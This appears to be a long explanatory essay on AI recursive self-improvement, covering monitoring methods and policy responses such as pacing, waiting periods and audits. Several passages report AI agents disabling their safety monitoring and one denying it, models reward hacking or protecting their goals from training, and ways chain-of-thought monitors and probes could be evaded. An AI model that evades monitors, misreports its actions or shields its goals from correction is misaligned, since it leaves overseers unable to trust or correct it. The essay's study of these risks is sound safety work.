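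Agents also shouldn't be able to alter the systems that monitor them. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that OpenAI agents disabled safety monitoring during routine coding tasks, for reasons still unknown, and that one agent denied doing so.

### Reviewing what agents write

A company that gives agents access to its code needs to check their changes. In Anthropic's test, Claude's automatic review caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* also lists code review by agents among the company's defences.

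But Anthropic measured how well Claude catches accidental bugs. A misaligned model sabotaging its successor would try to make its changes look harmless, so the test gives little evidence of how often review would catch deliberate sabotage. The company could measure this by having one team hide harmful changes in ordinary code and counting how many the reviewers notice.

Adding more AI reviewers might not help much. If each reviewer missed two-thirds of serious bugs, and their mistakes were independent, five reviewers together would miss only about 13%. But five copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same bugs. They might also share the flaw that led another copy to write a harmful change. An older model or one from another company would make more independent mistakes, though it might not understand the code as well.

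Human reviewers are even more independent, but Anthropic warns that they will delay AI development if they can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. They could concentrate on changes to graders, monitors and training data, where a mistake is most likely to affect later models. Agents could then work quickly on everything else, such as tools that display experiment results.

### Reading a model's reasoning

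Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI reads this text to detect misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, early 2025) found that monitoring a model's reasoning could catch cheating far better than examining its actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o, a weaker model, could monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. That was encouraging because a company could use an older model it trusted to watch a newer one.

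The method depends on the model having no incentive to hide its reasoning. If developers penalise suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to misbehave without writing them down. OpenAI therefore tries to train models on their results and not on their reasoning. Pachocki wrote that this was the main reason the company hid the reasoning of its o1-preview model from customers. If customers had seen it, OpenAI might have been pressed to make it more presentable.

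Researchers knew early on that the method might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, called it promising but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, added that it might stop working if developers changed training methods or data, or just made their models larger.

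In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

- Models now mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, so they can no longer keep their training fully separate from the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. OpenAI had earlier found that they struggled to do so, and had considered this reassuring.
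- Models have become much more capable without writing out any reasoning, so they can do more that leaves no written trace.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on Astra's system card, concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring works substantially less well for Astra than for Sol. Astra is much better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and at working without it.

The method is still useful, because a complicated scheme involving many agents probably requires them to write to each other, as the agents did in July. But a model might be able to add one harmful line to a training program without writing any reasoning about it, and that kind of sabotage matters more for RSI. Pachocki is hopeful that OpenAI can make reasoning easier to monitor again. He expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring.

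### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity is the numbers its network computes as it works. Researchers can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany a particular behaviour. A probe can work even when the model writes out no reasoning.

OpenAI runs such detectors on every token that a monitored model produces. If they flag something, more expensive systems examine it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes these as a reviewer model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, after which humans respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of its internal traffic.

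Some evidence suggests that probes can detect the kind of behaviour seen in July. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that models show a clear internal signal when they engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time.

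But probes are most reliable for behaviour that researchers already know how to produce and label. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, reports that early probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were designed to detect misuse by customers, not misalignment. It adds that neither company had addressed whether reinforcement learning might teach a model to evade the probes. A model trained to avoid setting off a probe might learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour, much as it might learn to hide suspicious thoughts.

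*Rogue AI agents* objects more generally that finding a readable signal inside a model doesn't prove that the signal improves safety. Watching what the model does might work just as well. A company could test this by giving one team of monitors both probes and transcripts, giving another only transcripts, and comparing how much planted sabotage each team catches.

### Whether flaws would pass to successors

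These safeguards are all meant to catch harmful actions, but the greatest concern about RSI is that a flaw could pass from one generation of models to the next. Recent research has found some of the conditions that might let this happen, but it has not shown a frontier model corrupting its successor.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that during training the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The study doesn't show that GLM-5.3 changed any later model, or that it would protect a goal its developers opposed.

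Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned in a similar way in one training episode, which Mowshowitz describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2: The System Card* (November 2026). The model believed one answer was right but its grader expected another. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so being marked wrong for an honest answer might make the model less honest. The model reasoned that it could protect its honesty by giving the expected answer.

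It appeared to dismiss this idea but still gave the expected answer. Nobody can tell from one episode whether the reasoning influenced the choice. Anthropic did not consider the episode misaligned and found no wider pattern of self-preservation, but it built a test for whether models protect their goals from training. The episode also shows the value of written reasoning, since the answer alone would have looked ordinary.

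*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) examined a flaw that training itself can produce. Researchers from Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions chose the behavior the grader would reward more often.

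This result is worrying for research agents, because a model could learn to satisfy whatever measures its work instead of the person who assigned the work. But the run included no safety training, which might have reduced the effect, and the researchers gave the models artificial beliefs about what the grader would reward. All the versions also came from the same run, so the study shows how a trait can grow during training, but not how it might pass from one generation of models to the next.

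*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) provides a mathematical framework for why such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A simplified example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at practice tasks, divided equally among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn rewards in 1,000 attempts, but in only 10 if there are 1,000 environments. Working out what the grader rewards can earn rewards in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

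Automated research might strengthen this effect, because AI makes it easy to produce many different practice environments. The framework helps explain which traits training might favour, but it can't show that a particular frontier model has them or that a model would pass them on deliberately.

Reward-seeking could also appear in every generation without any model passing it on, because developers train each model in a similar way. Preventing sabotage wouldn't solve that problem, so developers would have to change the training, or at least detect the trait before using the model for research. Detection is difficult because a model that tries to please graders may also do well on alignment tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring, and audits that try to make the model misbehave. Auditors can change their approach when a model seems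 to recognise a test, but they can still miss flaws they don't think to look for.

### Automated safety research

Companies hope that the same agents that speed up AI research can also make alignment and monitoring better. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment is an encouraging example, though a limited one. It addressed the problem that people may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do. Researchers can study this now by having a weaker model train a stronger one, and measuring how much of the stronger model's ability survives:

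share of the gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's best score − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model learns from the weak one and gets 64.6%, it has recovered 23% of the 20-point gap, the share that Anthropic's two researchers achieved. The agents recovered 97%, which would be a score of 79.4% here.

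The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing ideas and sharing their findings with each other. Their compute cost about $22.50 per hour of work. They worked a combined 800 hours, while two people working normal hours for a week would put in about 80. The comparison therefore shows that many agents can do a lot of useful work cheaply, but not that one agent is four times as good as a researcher.

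The more serious limitation is that the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anyone who tries many ideas on the same test risks finding one that works only on that test, and agents can try ideas much faster than people. A company would need to check the best methods on new tasks and larger models before relying on them.

The experiment also needed correct answers to calculate the score. When a model knows more than any person, its supervisors may not have those answers, and this is the situation the research is meant to prepare for. If agents then found a way to raise a safety score without making the model safer, the company would have false confidence, which could be worse than having done no research.

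In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to build checks into automated safety training. They point out that safety training that works for one version of a model may not work for the next, so developers have to renew it. In each round, their system attacks the current model, uses the successful attacks to test different kinds of training on a small scale, and then carries out the most promising kind in full. It adopts the new version only if the model has become safer, still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. The system limits lost ability relative to the original model, so small losses can't build up unnoticed from one round to the next.

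They tried the system on four models, using a type of multi-message attack that the models had not seen in training. The attack's average success rate fell from 86% to 31%, compared with 57% for the most resistant frontier model they tested. This suggests that automated safety training can help against unfamiliar attacks. But the success rate measures whether a model refuses harmful requests from users, not whether it has harmful goals. People also designed the search process and the tests, which stayed the same in every round.

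Mowshowitz objects that an automated alignment researcher and an AI capable of RSI look like very similar technologies. An agent that can design a better safety method can probably design a better training method too. A company can still choose which work to give the agent, and Altman said OpenAI had moved a lot of compute to alignment research and monitoring. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether safety research is gaining on capabilities research or growing at the same pace. A company also can't rely on the first such agents' safety research to establish whether those agents are trustworthy, because it would already have to trust them to rely on their research.

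## Deciding whether to slow down, and by how much

Faster AI research leaves less time to build safeguards for the models it produces. If safety work falls behind, a company can carry on and try to catch up, or slow the growth of capabilities until safety work has caught up. In November 2026 Anthropic chose a modest slowdown. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a law that would make every frontier company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's own measures would gain days or weeks, and the law a few months.

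### Four possible courses

A company that carries on with safeguards develops AI about as fast as it can, adds protections as it goes, and holds back any model it can't protect. OpenAI's position in September was close to this. It said it would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't safeguard, but it kept working towards an automated AI researcher.

Pacing means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a certain level of capability appear, in one country or internationally. Companies keep training models, but more slowly.

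A pause stops all work, at least for a time. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. If all the leading companies pause together, none has to fall behind, but each needs to know that the others have stopped. Amodei supports pacing but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and later reached 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI signed it.

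The letter asks only for the ability to slow down, so people could sign it without agreeing that AI was already moving too fast. It argues that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, comparing the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing tools for slowing down before the government got involved.

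Anthropic had already called for joint action in June. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the aim as a multilateral regime of AI arms control. Anthropic supports a joint slowdown only if its competitors slow down too and someone can check that they have.

In September, Amodei set out a way to meet these conditions. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

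*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, backed the September call within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington dismissed the idea as a hoax. The executives' support committed them to little, because nobody had yet said how much anyone would have to slow down.

### Amodei's proposals in November

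On 30 November, Amodei proposed that after a company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it should have to wait before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make it much longer.

He wanted a rule that separates harmless uses of AI in research from full recursive self-improvement (RSI). For example, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data, and he sees no reason to stop them. A waiting period applies however much people are involved in the research, so no one has to decide when their direction of it has become a formality.

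But someone still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A company could train a series of slightly better models, none of which triggered the wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a version that would close this gap. Under a three-month lag, for example, a company could do AI research only with models no more capable than those it had three months earlier, so the lag would cover small improvements too.

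Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This could delay a model much longer than a fixed wait would, but it requires judging whether the model is safe enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over its use, because the science of assessing risk is still weak.

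Anthropic's 14-day wait tests the same idea. It doesn't apply to safety and security research, so for two weeks the people studying a new model's dangers will have a better tool than the people trying to build its successor. Parekh reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. The company regards these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

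Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by six weeks, from November to January, to give itself time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

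Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is a real sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic lied about such a public promise, an insider might expose it. Moving more than 100 people is harder to explain as part of the normal cycle, although some of their safety work may also make models more useful.

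### How much progress a wait costs

A waiting period doesn't stop research, because the company can keep using its previous model. How much it slows research depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model makes research four times as fast as it would be without AI, and the old model makes it three times as fast. Research during the wait would then run at three-quarters of the speed possible with the new model.

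In 14 days, researchers using the old model would do what would take 42 days without AI. With the new model they would have done 56 days' worth. The difference is 14 days of unaided work, which the new model could do in 3.5 days. The wait therefore sets the company back by 3.5 days. A 75-day wait, halfway between 60 and 90, would set it back by about 19 days. In general:

days lost = length of the wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

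The same wait delays research more when the new model is a bigger improvement. If the new model made research nine times as fast instead of four, the 14-day wait would delay research by over nine days. A waiting period therefore slows a sudden jump more than gradual progress, which is useful in a measure meant to prevent an intelligence explosion.

A waiting period also limits how often the feedback can repeat. If every model has to wait 60 days before it can help build the next, at most about six generations can be built in a year, even if training takes no time at all. With a 14-day wait, the limit is 26. In Burtsev's model of the feedback, a gain can grow by at most a factor of R<sub>AI</sub> in each development cycle. If R<sub>AI</sub> were 1.5, six cycles could multiply the gain by up to 11, and 26 cycles by up to nearly 38,000. Frontier training still takes months, so neither limit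 matters much yet. If automated research made training very fast, only the 60-day wait would seriously restrain the feedback.

### What the AI Futures Project's model shows

The AI Futures Project simulates how AI progress might speed up as models take over more of the research that builds their successors, with each better model speeding up the research further. To estimate a policy's effect, the forecasters change what the simulated company is allowed to do and see how much later AI reaches each milestone. One milestone is an AI that matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research. A later one is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

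| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days with each new model | About 2 weeks until full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with each new model | About 2 months until full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until nearly all white-collar work |
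| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because the rest of the research continues. Anthropic can spend those weeks improving its methods and its existing models, and the new run can use what the researchers have learned when it begins in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even if the true effect were twice the model's estimate, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by less than a week.

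A delay can still make one model safer without giving the rest of the world much more time. Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment before training, and six weeks could be enough to fix a particular weakness.

The estimates for waiting periods are larger than in the worked example because they cover a series of models, and each wait also delays the next model, so the delays add up. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

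Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their figures fit Lifland's but aren't independent evidence, because any mistake in the model would affect both.

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposed waiting period would gain much less time than that. In their results, a 14-day wait gains 37 days and a 60-day wait gains 126. At the 60-day rate, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because each additional day of waiting tends to gain less.

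### Why partial restrictions leak

Another reason why limiting one model may do little to slow a company is that the company can use more computing power for its other models. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise for other models made up for about 85% of that fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. The restriction freed about 15% of the total, and other models took up about 13%, so overall use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that when new controls come in, researchers will naturally find other uses for the compute.

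The figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning at one company, and they measure computing power, not progress. OpenAI's research could have slowed by more than 2%, because experiments on a weaker model may teach researchers less about the frontier. The restriction was for security, not to slow the company down. Even so, a rule that covers only the strongest model leaves most of a company's research free to continue, as Anthropic's training delay does.

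A limit on all capabilities research would be harder to evade. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the AI Futures Project proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then shift most of their capabilities research compute to serving customers and safety work. In one example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%.

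Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a company cut research from 64% of its compute to 15%, and its researchers otherwise worked as before, software progress would be about half as fast. Progress would slow further if the limit also reduced the number of AI researchers the company could run. The limit would weaken as the company bought more chips, since 15% of a larger total is more compute.

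A cap on compute would take effect immediately, while a waiting period would matter more later, as each new model made a bigger difference to research. So elifland and romeo would ideally combine the two. They slightly prefer a cap if governments can adopt only one, but think the choice is close enough that political feasibility should decide it.

The risk also depends on how a company allocates its compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51%. If the risk is 25%, the same change reduces it to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point under any rule Gan tested.

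This is only tentative evidence that a company could get most of the benefit without slowing down. Gan's model caps how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it can't show what a pause of several years would achieve. It also assumes that more compute for safety research reliably produces useful knowledge. If safety researchers mainly lack good ideas, or need time to understand what they have found, more chips will help less than the model predicts.

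### When two companies have to choose

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to examine when competition gives a company good reason to start RSI. In the model, two companies each decide whether to start RSI. A company that starts gains a benefit of 1, but each RSI process causes an expected harm of *r* to both companies.

If both start and the risks add up, each company gets 1 − 2*r*. A company that starts alone gets 1 − *r*, and its rival gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0. The table shows what one company gets for different levels of risk. In the last column, the risks don't add up, so a second RSI process causes no further harm.

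| Who starts RSI | Risks add up, *r* = 1/4 | Risks add up, *r* = 3/4 | Risks add up, *r* = 3/2 | Shared risk, *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this company | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only its rival | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *r* is 3/4, the companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If its rival starts, a company gets −1/2 by starting too and −3/4 by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets 1/4 by starting and 0 by holding back. Each company does better by starting whatever the other does, so both start and get −1/2, although both would have got 0 if neither had started.

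That happens only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both companies gain when both start. Above 1, starting harms a company more than it helps, whatever its rival does, so both should hold back even without an agreement. If the two companies' risks are additive, a company that believes *r* is above 1 can't use competition to justify starting.

It may be able to if the risk is shared, meaning that RSI is either catastrophic whoever does it or safe whoever does it, and nobody yet knows which. In the last column, a company does best by copying its rival. It should hold back if the rival does, but if the rival has already started, the danger exists anyway, so the company might as well take the benefit.

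Conitzer compares this to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one always does, the other is no safer sitting in the dark. He suspects AI companies could end up in this situation because each has become used to the others pushing ahead.

The two kinds of game call for different agreements. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each company gains by cheating even when it knows the other is keeping its promise, so an agreement needs penalties. When the risk is shared and greater than 1, neither company wants to start alone, so reliable information about the other may be enough.

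Under the shared-risk payoffs, a company does better to hold back if the probability that its rival will also hold back is more than 1/*r*. That threshold is two-thirds when *r* is 3/2, but only one-tenth when the expected harm is ten times the benefit (*r* = 10). A company that took the danger very seriously should therefore hold back even if it doubted that its rival would.

More competitors make holding back harder. If a company has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is about 59%, which is less than the two-thirds needed when *r* is 3/2.

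Conitzer deliberately keeps the model simple. Real companies don't face a single decision to start RSI, though he suggests a clear red line could create such a decision. The model also treats the companies as equally dangerous, while much of the argument for carrying on depends on one company being more careful than the others.

### The case for carrying on

A reader of StanislavKrym's post gives an example of this argument. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stopped and the rival carried on, the chance of things going well would fall by 20 percentage points.

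The calculation could change if stopping made a joint agreement more likely. Suppose such an agreement would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping alone would then be worthwhile only if it had more than a 57% chance of leading to an agreement. If the rival were nearly as careful, with a 75% chance of success, the required chance would fall to 25%. The case for staying in the race therefore depends heavily on how much safer the company is than its competitors, which it can't judge impartially.

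The same concern about rivals led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause alone. Amodei also worries about authoritarian states building powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A four-month delay would use up a large part of that lead if Chinese companies didn't slow down.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US lead over China should be measured in compute rather than months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and this advantage will matter more as AI improves, because the same chips can run more AI researchers and workers. On this view, the United States could slow down for a while and still recover its lead.

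The advantage is less secure if China can pool its compute and the United States can't, an objection Parrack considers. If four American companies divided their country's compute equally, each would have only a little over twice as much as a unified Chinese project. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American laboratories would also slow China, which is plausible to the extent that Chinese companies learn from American models.

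The expected benefits are a better argument against a long pause than against a short one. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay of a few months could cause similar deaths, but a delay of ten years would cause far more. Someone who sees even a modest chance of a catastrophe that a few months' delay could prevent might well accept that delay.

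A slowdown could also delay the AI that OpenAI hopes to use for alignment research and defence. A waiting period that exempts safety and security work, as Anthropic's does, would avoid part of that delay. A complete pause would stop companies from building better models for defence, although they could keep using the ones they have.

### Those who want a stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Anthony Aguirre heads, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

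Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models weren't yet capable enough to show the kinds of misbehaviour that safety researchers need to study. He compares studying those models to trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models much more informative, which is a good reason to slow down now. But the same argument could also become a reason never to stop development, since researchers will always have more to learn from next year's models.

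The mathematician Olle Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, regardless of what its competitors do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 km/h after reading the November essay.

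Häggström calculated that if people lost control of AI after six more generations of Claude, six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 84 days, assuming research stopped completely during each wait. At the speeds in the worked example, the six waits would delay it by only 21 days.

His main argument is moral. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent that, without waiting for others to agree. This is persuasive if stopping reduces the danger, but it might not if a less careful rival took the company's place. Those who support stopping alone also expect it to raise public awareness, and call the policy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Much of the disagreement is therefore about how stopping would affect the public, and nobody has good evidence of how large that effect would be.

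Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country wouldn't be enough.

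This answers the objection that a pause would hand the lead to China, since it includes a plan for what to do if China doesn't cooperate. But it needs the American government to stop companies that compete fiercely, and then to judge correctly whether China is cooperating. Larsen and Dean offer a more gradual route to the same goal. They think the year gained by their cap on compute would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use that year to set up something more lasting.

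A pause also needs a condition for ending it. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which RSI would make sense. One person left because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, including fixing weaknesses in computer security, deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI, and making sure that an AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

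Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because people imagined very different outcomes. Some expected a more powerful version of today's AI, and others an AI whose reasoning people couldn't follow at all. Better computer security might be enough for the first, but wouldn't do much about the second. Without agreement on what the danger is, companies could meet one set of conditions and declare RSI safe while other people still thought it reckless.

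Some slowing is possible even in a race, although some critics believe that nobody will slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, the mathematician who doubted Anthropic's motives, told Scientific American in June that a pause was "literally impossible" and that Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk publicly backed Amodei's call three months later, though backing a proposal is much easier than obeying a law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since delayed some training, but the delays were small.

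### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Anthropic would also have commercial reasons to want rules that slow its competitors. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The charge of regulatory capture would be strongest if the rules also covered new companies, which would be least able to withstand a long delay.

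Amodei replied in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level. He accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much compute, but he doesn't expect only one or a few companies to survive.

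The details of the November proposals partly support him. The proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company that mainly wanted comfortable regulation would be more likely to ask for one national standard and protection from lawsuits.

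A waiting period is also hardest on the company with the best model. That company has to keep its newest model out of capabilities research, while a company behind the frontier can use its own newest model immediately. This narrows the gap between them, at least until the follower's models are capable enough for the rule to cover them.

But Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every leading company slowed by the same proportion, each would roughly keep its place, and customers would have less reason to expect a newcomer to overtake the leaders. Capping the percentage of compute used for research could favour the leaders more directly, because 15% of a very large company's chips may be more than a smaller rival has in total. The same fixed allowance for every company would avoid this, but it would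 slow the largest companies most, giving them the strongest reason to oppose it.

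## Checking a developer's claims from outside

Nearly everything the public knows about automated AI research, including whether companies keep their promises to slow down, comes from the companies doing it. Most legal duties begin when a company releases a model. A company could therefore hand its research to agents and keep the resulting models in-house without triggering those duties, even though this is how recursive self-improvement (RSI) would happen. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that some of the best-known recent incidents involved unreleased models. Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic in 2026, which partly closes this gap, but they are there at the company's invitation.

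### What the law requires before release

Until recently, AI safety laws in the United States mostly aimed at transparency. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois because nobody yet knew exactly what form the risks would take. California's law, SB 53, explicitly covers a developer's internal use of its own models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it requires for internal use |
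|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, and regular summaries of the company's risk assessments for the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties close to California's, after amendments |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026; signing the code is voluntary | Risk assessment throughout development, for models bound for the European market |

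Under SB 53, a large developer sends its summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The law doesn't require an outsider to check them, and it sets no limit on how much research AI may do. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition covers a model that escapes its developer's control and does harm on that scale, but not a rapid acceleration of research by itself.

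SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A company that has trained one larger model must still publish a framework, but some of the most capable models now fall below the threshold meant to identify them.

The European threshold is ten times lower. But the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, so a model used only for a company's own research could fall outside it. Under the code, developers should consider risks from the start of training, but their main report to the European authorities is due only when the model goes on the market.

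Federal testing in the United States has a similar weakness. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials wanted to understand the risks before the models reached the market, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House then developed a framework for vetting frontier models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that companies could choose whether to take part and that the public would not see the framework's details.

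### Published figures and incident reports

If a developer regularly publishes figures on how much of its research is automated, outsiders can see the trend. For example, if the share of work that Claude leads rose from 26% to 60% in a year, they would know that Anthropic's research had changed a great deal. But the company chooses the definitions and wording, and it can give a misleading impression without saying anything false.

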